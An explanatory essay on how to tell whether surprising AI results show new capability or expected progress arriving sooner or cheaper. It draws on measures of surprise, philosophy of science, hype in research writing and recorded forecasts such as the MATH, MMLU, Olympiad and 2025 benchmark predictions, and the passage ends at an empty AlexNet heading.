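# Surprising results in AI: new capability, or expected outcomes reached sooner and at lower cost?

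## What can make an AI result surprising?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Most current systems come from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a large body of examples. AI researchers call the finished program a model. Because nobody wrote its rules by hand, they often cannot tell beforehand what it will be able to do, and they quite often report being surprised by the results.

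An AI result can be surprising in two ways. The system may do something that no earlier system could do and that few people had foreseen, or it may do something people already expected of AI, but sooner than they thought or with less computing power. Anyone who plans from past surprises needs to know which kind they were, since an expected ability that arrives early calls for moving the dates in a plan, while an unforeseen ability may call for a different plan.

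### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. The score is the share of tasks a system got right. It doesn't show whether a rise came from a larger model, a better training method or more time to think about each question.

AI models use computing power, or compute, in both training and inference. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, which happens once. Inference compute is the amount the finished model uses each time it answers a question. A tester can use more inference compute without changing the model, for instance by having it produce a hundred answers and picking the best. Two scores for the same model can therefore differ because one tester allowed more inference compute than the other.

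Capability is the set of tasks a system can do within a stated budget of time, money or compute. Efficiency is how much it gets done per unit of those resources on tasks it can already do. Suppose a program solves 30 out of 100 problems with an hour for each. If a new version solves the same 30 in ten minutes each, its efficiency has risen. If the new version solves 40 with an hour for each, its capability at that budget has risen. But the old version might have solved the extra ten problems with a day for each.

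### Timing, cost and kind

An AI result can surprise people by coming earlier or later than they expected, by costing less or more, or by being of a kind they did not expect at all. Suppose specialists expect a program to pass a certain medical examination in ten years. If a program passes next year, the surprise is about timing. If a program passes in the tenth year but runs on a cheap laptop, the surprise is about cost. If a program trained only to translate between English and French can also do arithmetic, the surprise is about kind. A single result can be surprising in more than one of these ways.

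All of these depend on what somebody expected. If that person wrote down probabilities, information theory can measure the surprise in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave the event. Either result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and an event given a probability of one in sixteen carries four.

If a forecaster gives an AI result a 5% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 95% chance of arriving by 2040, and it arrives in 2025, the forecaster's surprise is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits. This includes the surprise that the result arrived by 2040 at all, since anything that arrives by 2025 has also arrived by 2040. That part is only −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, so nearly all of the surprise, about 4.2 bits, is about timing.

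People with different expectations would find the same event more surprising or less so. The table adds two more invented forecasters, one who thought the result was fairly likely to come early and one who doubted it would come at all.

| Forecaster | Chance by 2025 | Chance by 2040 | Surprise at arrival in 2025 | Part due to its arriving by 2040 | Part due to the early date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
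| Expected it, but later | 5% | 95% | 4.3 bits | 0.07 bits | 4.2 bits |
| Thought an early date plausible | 40% | 95% | 1.3 bits | 0.07 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Doubted it would come | 0.1% | 2% | 10.0 bits | 5.6 bits | 4.3 bits |

Someone who doubted that AI could achieve a result has good reason to rethink what AI can do when it happens. Someone who expected the result later has reason to rethink their timeline, but one early result is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Only a run of early results would show that the forecasts were too slow. Researchers who want to learn from surprise therefore look for recorded forecasts instead of relying on what people remember having thought.

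The arithmetic cannot handle a pure surprise about kind, because nobody assigns a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. A low figure for "by 2040" also does not rule out a new capability. The forecaster may have been 95% sure because she expected somebody to invent a new method in those fifteen years. A result can therefore be one that the forecaster expected and still show a new capability in the system.

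### Surprise and explanation

A result that brings many bits may still turn out to be easy to explain afterwards. The question of whether a machine can truly surprise its builders is older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace commented on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator designed by Charles Babbage. She held that the engine does not originate anything and does only what people know how to order it to do. The longer passage, which Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces online, is less dismissive than this famous line. Lovelace denied the engine any "power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", but she also expected it to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulae to suit the machine and would see many subjects in a new light as a result.

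In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and attributed this mostly to his own haste. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points of a circuit, forget the assumption, and then find that the experiment came out differently. He thought the objection rested on a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the belief that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, which would mean there was no merit in working them out.

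Elsewhere in the paper, Turing gave a clearer example. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The program was deterministic and Turing knew every instruction in it, but someone who saw only its replies could not foresee what it would do.

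That answers the claim that machines never surprise us, but it barely addresses Lovelace's own claim about origination, since a person can be surprised by a machine that only carries out orders. Turing expected his critic to say that such surprises come from a creative act in the observer and that the machine deserves no credit for them. He remarked that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine.

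Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, later gave names to this difference. In *Experiments versus models* (2005), she compared two ways of studying an economy. An economist can write down a mathematical model (a set of equations, not a trained program) and work out what follows from it, or put people in a laboratory and watch them trade. The economist who builds the model knows what went into it, and can always use it to explain its consequences, though they may be unexpected. Morgan calls this surprise, and later writers call it mere surprise. A laboratory experiment can produce surprise too, but it can also produce confoundment, a result "both surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory".

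Morgan's example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave each student a card with a limit price, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. He took these prices from a standard model of supply and demand, which also predicted the price at which the market should settle. The students then bargained in pairs. They made more sales than the model predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium at all. He could learn this only because his rules let the students trade at a range of prices. If the rules had forced them to behave as the model assumed, the market would have settled at the predicted price and the exercise would not have tested the model. Morgan adds that experimenters first suspect a fault in the design, and treat such a pattern as real only after it has survived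 many repetitions with small changes.

AI systems don't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. A trained model is a program, and an engineer who kept the data, the code and the random numbers could in principle retrace every step that led to an output. But a record of billions of multiplications doesn't explain why the model can do arithmetic, and Morgan's definition depends on explanation. When a chess program finds an unexpected sacrifice after searching millions of positions, the search explains the move, so the result is merely surprising. When a trained model succeeds where the accepted theory of learning predicted that it must fail, the result is confounding until someone corrects the theory. Whether a result is surprising or confounding therefore depends on how good the builders' theory of the system was, not on the fact that they built it.

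Steven French and Alice Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, question whether two categories are enough, because pure reasoning has sometimes changed a science. Under the two categories, thought experiments and derivations on paper should never do more than merely surprise, since they involve no contact with the world. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had drawn that conclusion about proofs, arguing that someone surprised by the end of a proof has not yet understood it. One of French and Murphy's cases against this is Galileo's thought experiment about Aristotle's physics, in which heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo asked what would happen to a heavy ball tied to a light one. The pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should fall faster. The light ball should also hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly. This contradiction was a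 problem for Aristotle's theory, and Galileo found it by reasoning alone.

Their other main case is Einstein's 1905 derivation of *E* = *mc*², which was surprising even though the paper was only three pages long. Surprise at a proof therefore doesn't come only from losing track of its many steps. Physicists already knew of a link between mass and energy, since Friedrich Hasenöhrl had derived *E* = (4/3)*mc*² for electromagnetic radiation. Einstein's new contribution was to show that the relation followed from general principles about space and time. Lise Meitner, who later used the equation with Otto Frisch to explain nuclear fission, heard Einstein present the derivation in 1909. More than fifty years later, she wrote that she still remembered the lecture because of it.

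French and Murphy say that whether the equation was confounding in Morgan's sense depends on which theory is taken as given. Einstein derived the equation from special relativity, which therefore explains it, so against that background it is merely surprising. It comes close to confounding against the older physics of electromagnetism, in which most of his readers worked and which had no place for such a derivation.

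French and Murphy borrow a phrase from the philosopher Adrian Currie for the kind of surprise that Morgan's terms leave out. In *The Argument from Surprise* (2018), which is about computer simulations, Currie calls a surprise productive when it leads researchers to change, or at least re-examine, the ideas they use to explain their subject. His example is a simulation of how sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, walked. The simulation contained only what the investigators had put in, but its unexpected outcome led them to re-examine their explanations. Currie agrees with Morgan that a simulation brings no new observations, but it fills out and tests ideas that people already have, which can be enough to overturn some of them.

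I think French and Murphy have the better of this exchange.

A result can be important even if it can be traced back to its ingredients. This matters for AI proofs in particular, because every line can be inspected whether or not the proof contains a new idea. Conversely, a system may gain a surprising and valuable capability without changing the science. In a footnote, French and Murphy mention a suggestion that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, surprised people without disrupting their theories. They set the case aside because the program doesn't explain the shapes it predicts, and so is not a theoretical derivation of the kind they study.

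### Capability and efficiency in a formal model

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives exact definitions of capability and efficiency for AI research. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asks whether AI systems that help to build better AI systems could make progress accelerate without more computers or researchers. The standard economic model of research adds up all effort into a single number. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT language models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single number with two quantities, capability and efficiency.

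In the model, AI research is a large collection of tasks. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency, ν, is the output per unit of inference compute on a task that AI can perform. People can also contribute to those tasks, but no amount of compute helps with the rest. Efficiency multiplied by the stock of computers gives *X*, the research labour that machines supply, measured in units of one human researcher. *L* is the number of human researchers.

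The decisive assumption concerns how the tasks combine. Tadepalli takes them to be complements, which means that extra work on one task is worth little while another lags behind. A laboratory that writes code a thousand times faster but chooses its experiments at the old speed does not make discoveries a thousand times faster. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, expresses how easily one task can make up for another, and for complements it lies between 0 and 1. Total research output *R* then has two ceilings:

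*R* ≤ *L* + *X*  and  *R* ≤ *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Neither capability nor efficiency can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and that AI can do half of the tasks. Even with unlimited compute, output cannot exceed about 5.9 times what the human researchers would produce alone, because they still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, that ceiling rises to about 370 times. But if the machines supply only as much labour as the human staff (*X* equals *L*), output can at most double, whatever share of the tasks AI can do, because wider capability only spreads the same compute over more tasks.

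This conclusion depends on the tasks being complements. If they were good substitutes, with σ above 1, a laboratory could raise its output without limit by adding more cheap machine labour to the automated tasks, and efficiency could substitute for capability. The evidence on this is thin. Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from an earlier model of AI automation, and notes that published estimates of a closely related quantity, how readily research compute can replace research labour, range from not at all to easily.

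The definitions also separate capability from efficiency in an unusual way. If a model writes better code at the same cost, most people would call that a gain in capability, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did in an earlier analysis. Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency because the model could already do the task. Even an AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient, since capability here covers only tasks that humans can do. This classification suits a model of research output, but it would count some of the most striking surprises about kind as gains in efficiency.

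### Why capability needs a budget

In Tadepalli's model, there are tasks that AI can't do however much compute it has. Such limits are rare outside the model. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language, in which a simple program can check every step. Another simple program could list all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and run the checker on each. Given unlimited time, this procedure would find a proof of every statement that is provable in that language. Theorem-proving systems developed since then are more efficient, but they can't prove anything in that language that this procedure couldn't.

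Checking every string gives a computer this capability only in theory, because the search would take too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of 1,000 symbols. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35.

A claim about capability is incomplete without a stated computing budget. With one day on a thousand processors, the listing program will prove next to nothing, so a system that finds a proof of 1,000 symbols within that budget can do something the listing program cannot. A different budget would change which proofs the listing program can find.

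By the same reasoning, we can examine any claim that a new system is merely more efficient by asking how much more compute the old system would have needed to do the same task. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap closes in about two years, so it is fair to call it a difference in efficiency. The gap between the listing program and a search that could finish within the age of the universe would take more than three thousand years to close. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, and a large enough unexpected drop in cost can amount to a new capability for everyone who couldn't afford the task before.

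## How do researchers report surprise, and do recorded forecasts bear them out?

Most of the evidence about what people expected of AI comes from what they said after seeing the results. AI researchers express surprise in paper abstracts, interviews and surveys, while companies and journalists use stronger words. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives several examples from the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. News reports called the chatbot "breathtaking" and "dazzling". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that the "giant leap" had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, told an interviewer that the progress had "completely caught [him] off guard".

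These statements may well be sincere, but they are poor measures of surprise. Neither man had published a probability that anyone could check against the event. Both were also speaking about an event that was already famous for being surprising, and colleagues who had expected it had less reason to give interviews. Company announcements are also selective, because the company decides which scores to publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in a 2026 review of forecasts that Anthropic's model announcements often lead with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Many companies tune their models to do well on this benchmark.

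### Surprise as a way of writing

Linguists call phrases such as "surprisingly" or "against all expectations" surprise markers. *To our great surprise …* (2019) counted 439 of them in 320 research articles, or about 1.4 per article. *La mise en scène de la surprise dans les écrits scientifiques* (2017) examined 344 articles in the human sciences and concluded that the surprise is rarely spontaneous. Authors mostly use stock phrases, deliberately, to strengthen an argument. A writer can set up an expectation and then overturn it, whether or not anybody held it.

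*Surprise markers in applied linguistics research articles* (2020) compared 160 articles from two periods thirty years apart. The newer articles were 2.37 times more likely to express a surprise without explaining it, and 2.28 times more likely to leave it unresolved. Growing pressure on academics to promote their work is a likelier cause than a rise in what Morgan calls confoundments, which are surprises that cannot be explained. The researchers also suggested this pressure as a cause. An unexplained surprise in a paper is therefore only weak evidence that no explanation exists.

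The broadest of these counts, *Surprise as a knowledge emotion in research articles* (2024), covers 640 articles in applied linguistics, history, biology and mechanical engineering, but none in computer science. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for machine learning papers. Researchers have measured promotional wording in those papers, which is related to surprise but not the same, since an author can call an expected result "groundbreaking".

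Promotional wording has become more common across the sciences. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, tracked 139 adjectives through 2.39 million abstracts of medical research that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1985 and 2020. The use of 133 of them increased. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, searched 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 for a similar list of words and found that their use increased in all 23 fields, and markedly faster since 2023.

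In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) analysed the abstracts of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Sensational terms rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in papers from other fields on the same preprint server. The increase is about 50%, but it adds only about one word to a 150-word abstract. The terms also come from research on biomedical writing. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "robust", "efficient" and "novel", which machine learning authors often use as plain technical description.

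Counting words can't show whether strong language described strong results. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate style from content in 8,485 submissions to ICLR, another large conference, from 2017 to 2025. For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results and left out the authors' framing. A model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts, each in a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived doctoral student or a famous researcher. Finally, a model compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one in each pair that made stronger claims.

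From these choices the team calculated a strength π for every abstract, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which abstract A beats abstract B with probability

π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The rhetorical score is the logarithm of π, so an abstract that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them. Computer science graduates judged 69 of the comparisons, and their majority vote matched the model's choice in 88.4% of them.

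On this measure, ICLR abstracts became slightly more modest between 2018 and 2022 and then much bolder after 2023. Much of the recent rise probably comes from the use of language models for writing. Qiu and colleagues estimated that, in submissions for 2024 and 2025, language models had written 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the least bold tenth. The earlier decline seems to conflict with the longer rise in sensational words at NeurIPS, but authors may have used stronger words for stronger results in those years, which would raise the count of such words without changing the rhetorical score.

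### What publication rewards

Scientists have good reasons to value unexpected results. They learn little from a result that everyone foresaw, and *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi, 2019) links breakthroughs to unusual combinations of problems, methods and audiences. Breakthroughs occur most often when people from one field publish a solution for readers in a distant one.

The same preference gives authors a motive to make their results look unexpected. After allowing for reviewers' ratings, year and subfield, Qiu and colleagues found that one extra unit of rhetorical score was associated with about 24 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. An extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Reviewers showed no preference for bold abstracts, with a correlation of −0.015 between rhetoric and rating. This doesn't prove that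 bold writing causes the extra attention, because authors who know they have an important result may write more boldly about it, and reviewers' ratings are only a rough measure of importance. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports the same association for scientific writing more generally. Millar and colleagues found that the growth of promotional words in abstracts follows their growth in grant applications, which suggests that researchers acquire part of the habit when applying for funding.

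Unexpected results do not always bring a reward, though. In *On the search for and appreciation of unexpected results in data mining*, Zimmermann complains that his field, which is closely related to machine learning, ignores results that contradict earlier claims. In one of his cases, a team found that CBA, a method for sorting data into classes, did no better than existing methods, and a leading European conference rejected the team's paper. By August 2012 that paper had 17 citations, against 1,582 for the original CBA paper. In another case, a team tested several programs that find patterns in networks and found that many of the published reasons for their speed did not hold up. Running times depended strongly on how well the data set fit the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory.

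Zimmermann calls his evidence anecdotal, and the citation counts are not a fair comparison, because everyone who uses a method cites the paper that introduced it. But if he is even partly right, readers of the literature see surprising successes far more often than surprising failures, and would therefore overestimate how often AI does better than people expected.

### Hindsight

Promotion makes a result look more surprising than it was, but memory can have the opposite effect. Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered their predictions as closer to the real outcomes than they had been. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, or the "knew it all along" effect.

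It can be rational to revise a probability estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the fifth ball will be blue is 50%. If it is blue, an observer should conclude that blue was slightly more likely than 50% all along, because the draw is evidence about what the urn contains. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the revised estimate is 4/7, or about 57%. Hindsight bias is any revision beyond what the evidence supports, and Fischhoff and Beyth believed that it accounted for much of the revision people make in real life.

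An AI researcher who decides after a success that it was inevitable for language models may be drawing a sound lesson or misremembering their earlier opinion. Without a record of that opinion, neither the researcher nor anyone else can tell which.

The effect is well known, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's first hindsight experiment, under the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, of which one succeeded and two failed. For related work on how people judge the results of scientific experiments, the entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful replication, which had 608 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

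Explaining an event also makes it seem less surprising. In *Surprise* (2013), participants read short stories with unexpected endings and rated the endings as less surprising when asked to explain them. They also found a familiar mishap, such as losing a wallet, less surprising than an unusual one, such as losing a belt, apparently because an explanation came to mind more easily. A scientist who has spent months working out why a result occurred is therefore unlikely to report accurately how surprising she first found it. These experiments used political events, laboratory findings and everyday stories. There seems to be no similar study of AI researchers, so it is unknown how much this effect distorts their reports.

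### The MATH and MMLU contests

Recorded forecasts avoid both problems, because the forecaster commits to a number before anyone has a reason to promote the result or a chance to misremember what they expected. The best-known early record in AI concerns two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. When it came out in September 2020, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 44%, compared with about 25% for guessing. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, with no answer choices provided. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%.

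In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, predicted the best scores on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks in June 2022. Cotra reports that they expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH, and the best score was 50%. The MMLU score rose by 24 points instead of the expected 13, and the gain on MATH was roughly seven times as large as they expected.

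The superforecasters had also thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Machine learning researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the contest's forecasts for MATH were higher than his own, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

In mid-2022, he recorded new predictions for July 2023, this time as full probability distributions. The outcome for MATH fell at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a score at or below the one that occurred, and the outcome for MMLU fell at his 66th. Both are near the middle of his distributions, where outcomes should often fall if the forecasts are well judged. Two results can't establish that he had become reliable, but they show that he could correct his earlier, large underestimates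 of progress on these benchmarks within a year.

Surveys of experts cover a wider range of tasks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 answers were reasonably good overall, though AI progressed faster than the researchers had expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. The 2022 answers were less accurate. The researchers expected it to take several years for a program to write a high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey, and according to Cotra, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones.

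### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students, and its gold medal was a target for AI long before any system came close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored at the gold level. That amounts to 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists.

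Both groups expected the medal eventually. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. The superforecasters therefore saw an even chance of the medal by 2035, which accounts for one of their 5.4 bits of surprise. The other 4.4 bits came from the early date.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, had already forecast the same event in a debate in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps more plausible, and they looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed. Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The outcome therefore favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by odds of at least two to one, or one bit of evidence.

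One bit is a small penalty in a dispute about the whole course of AI development. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the medal was at least twice as likely as Christiano thought, not that it was likely. Smooth progress that was faster than Christiano assumed would also produce an early medal, so the medal does not show that progress was abrupt. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem of a contest in those years, and in 2025 both gold-level systems failed on the sixth and last problem.

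### Forecasts for 2025

Late in 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers to predict how AI would develop over the following year. Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 people with what happened. Five of the questions were about benchmarks. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
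|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI considers Cybench, which forecasters underestimated by 20 points, the only clear miss. But it made that assessment when the best known OSWorld score was 66.3%, a figure it later corrected to 72.6%. After the correction, the OSWorld forecast was almost 13 points too low, a larger error than on SWE-bench Verified.

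Some respondents' explanations suggest why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Several based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed rather than on the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity tasks may be good at attacks and would attract scrutiny. This mistake about corporate behaviour would have lowered their forecasts even if they had judged the technology correctly.

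On SWE-bench Verified the forecasters were too optimistic, predicting a rise of about 16 points when the actual rise was 9. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were to blame, since earlier analyses had put the error rate between 5% and 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every sound problem would score about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been out of reach for any model that simply solved the problems correctly. Some models could still pass faulty tests, perhaps because they had seen the problems in training. The audit found evidence of that exposure too.

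The most prominent forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they concluded that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had described. That was still fast by ordinary standards. The grading weakens the case for the original dates but doesn't refute the scenario's later stages, which depend on AI systems speeding up their own development.

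Outside the benchmarks, the survey's respondents overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

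Almost half of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the part for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of 4.8.

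Cotra wrote in 2023 that many experts would soon be surprised again. The surprises on these five benchmarks were moderate, but that does not show that people learned between 2021 and 2025 to predict benchmark scores, because the two groups of forecasters were very different. The 2021 participants were generalists with strong forecasting records. AI Digest recruited its respondents through social media and its own newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People with such views would probably have given higher forecasts in 2021 too.

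### What a missed forecast can show

Most of these forecasters were predicting the best score on a certain date. An outcome far from the forecast shows that they misjudged the pace of progress, the starting point, or the benchmark itself, but it isn't enough to show that a system has gained a new kind of ability. A rise from 7% to 50% on MATH could mean that models had acquired forms of reasoning earlier models lacked, or that they made fewer mistakes in reasoning that earlier models could already do. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at which problems the models solved and how much compute an older model would have needed to solve them.

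A correct forecast doesn't rule out a new capability either. The median forecast for FrontierMath was less than one point off, but no system could have solved some of the problems a year before they were solved at the end of 2025. The number of missed forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how many new abilities have appeared.

The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share causes. MMLU and MATH measured the same generation of language models over the same twelve months, so whatever made those models better than expected raised both scores. One shared cause is spending. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, while Cotra thought a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Even forecasters who knew exactly how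 training compute affects scores would predict scores that were too low on every benchmark if they underestimated how much compute companies would buy.

One-year forecasts are also weak evidence about the longer term. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone may expect fast progress on benchmarks and slow progress in the economy, because doing well on a tidy test is easier than replacing a worker. The SWE-bench Verified result gives such a person very little reason to change their forecast for 2040.

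A few recorded forecasts come closer to being about new kinds of capability. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as writing a history essay, instead of what scores it would reach. Because they had already given dates for these tasks, an early arrival was mainly a surprise about timing.

Respondents to the survey for 2025 also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. It did, which is a surprise of 1.7 bits. A model could reach the high level by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first would be difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they underestimated how much the models could help beginners. Their written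 reasons show which ability they misjudged, which would not have been clear from the percentage alone. The result does depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and a cautious company may raise the level before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* stated an expectation about methods as well as scores. Accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and the paper said that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. The score of 50% in June 2022 can't confirm or refute that, because it doesn't show how the model's builders achieved it. Testing the claim would require training a larger model with the old methods and measuring its accuracy.

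## Were the famous benchmark jumps breaks in a trend?

Forecasts show what people expected of AI, but people can misjudge a trend that was plain from published scores, so the scores themselves provide another check. Once a benchmark has been in use for a few years, anyone can work out how fast the best score was rising and whether a new result fits. A trend break is a result well above or below what the earlier rate of progress predicted for its date.

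### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has also looked for trend breaks in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the test. The researchers extend the old trend to the date of the new result and convert the difference into years:

jump in years = (observed score − predicted score) / yearly rate of progress

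Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The old trend predicts 610 units today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units ahead of the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) applied the test to 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the strength of explosives. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, but judged only 20 of them to be clear departures from an established trend. In the other cases, the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend. The researchers had picked technologies that looked likely to contain jumps, so trend breaks are probably rarer elsewhere.

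Whether a jump breaks a trend depends on the measure used and the curve drawn through the earlier data. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but may not have been ahead in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a steeper curve that also fits the earlier data. Land speed records contain no ten-year jumps if one straight line is fitted to the whole period, but four if each era gets its own line.

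The formula divides by the old rate of progress, so any advance looks very large if that rate was low. If there was no earlier progress, the result is undefined.

The ten-year threshold suits bridges better than AI. An AI benchmark may be useful for only three years, so a jump of two years' progress is large. A system can pass human level without breaking a trend. The best chess program's rating rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump, although programs overtook the world champion in that time.

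### AlexNet (2012)

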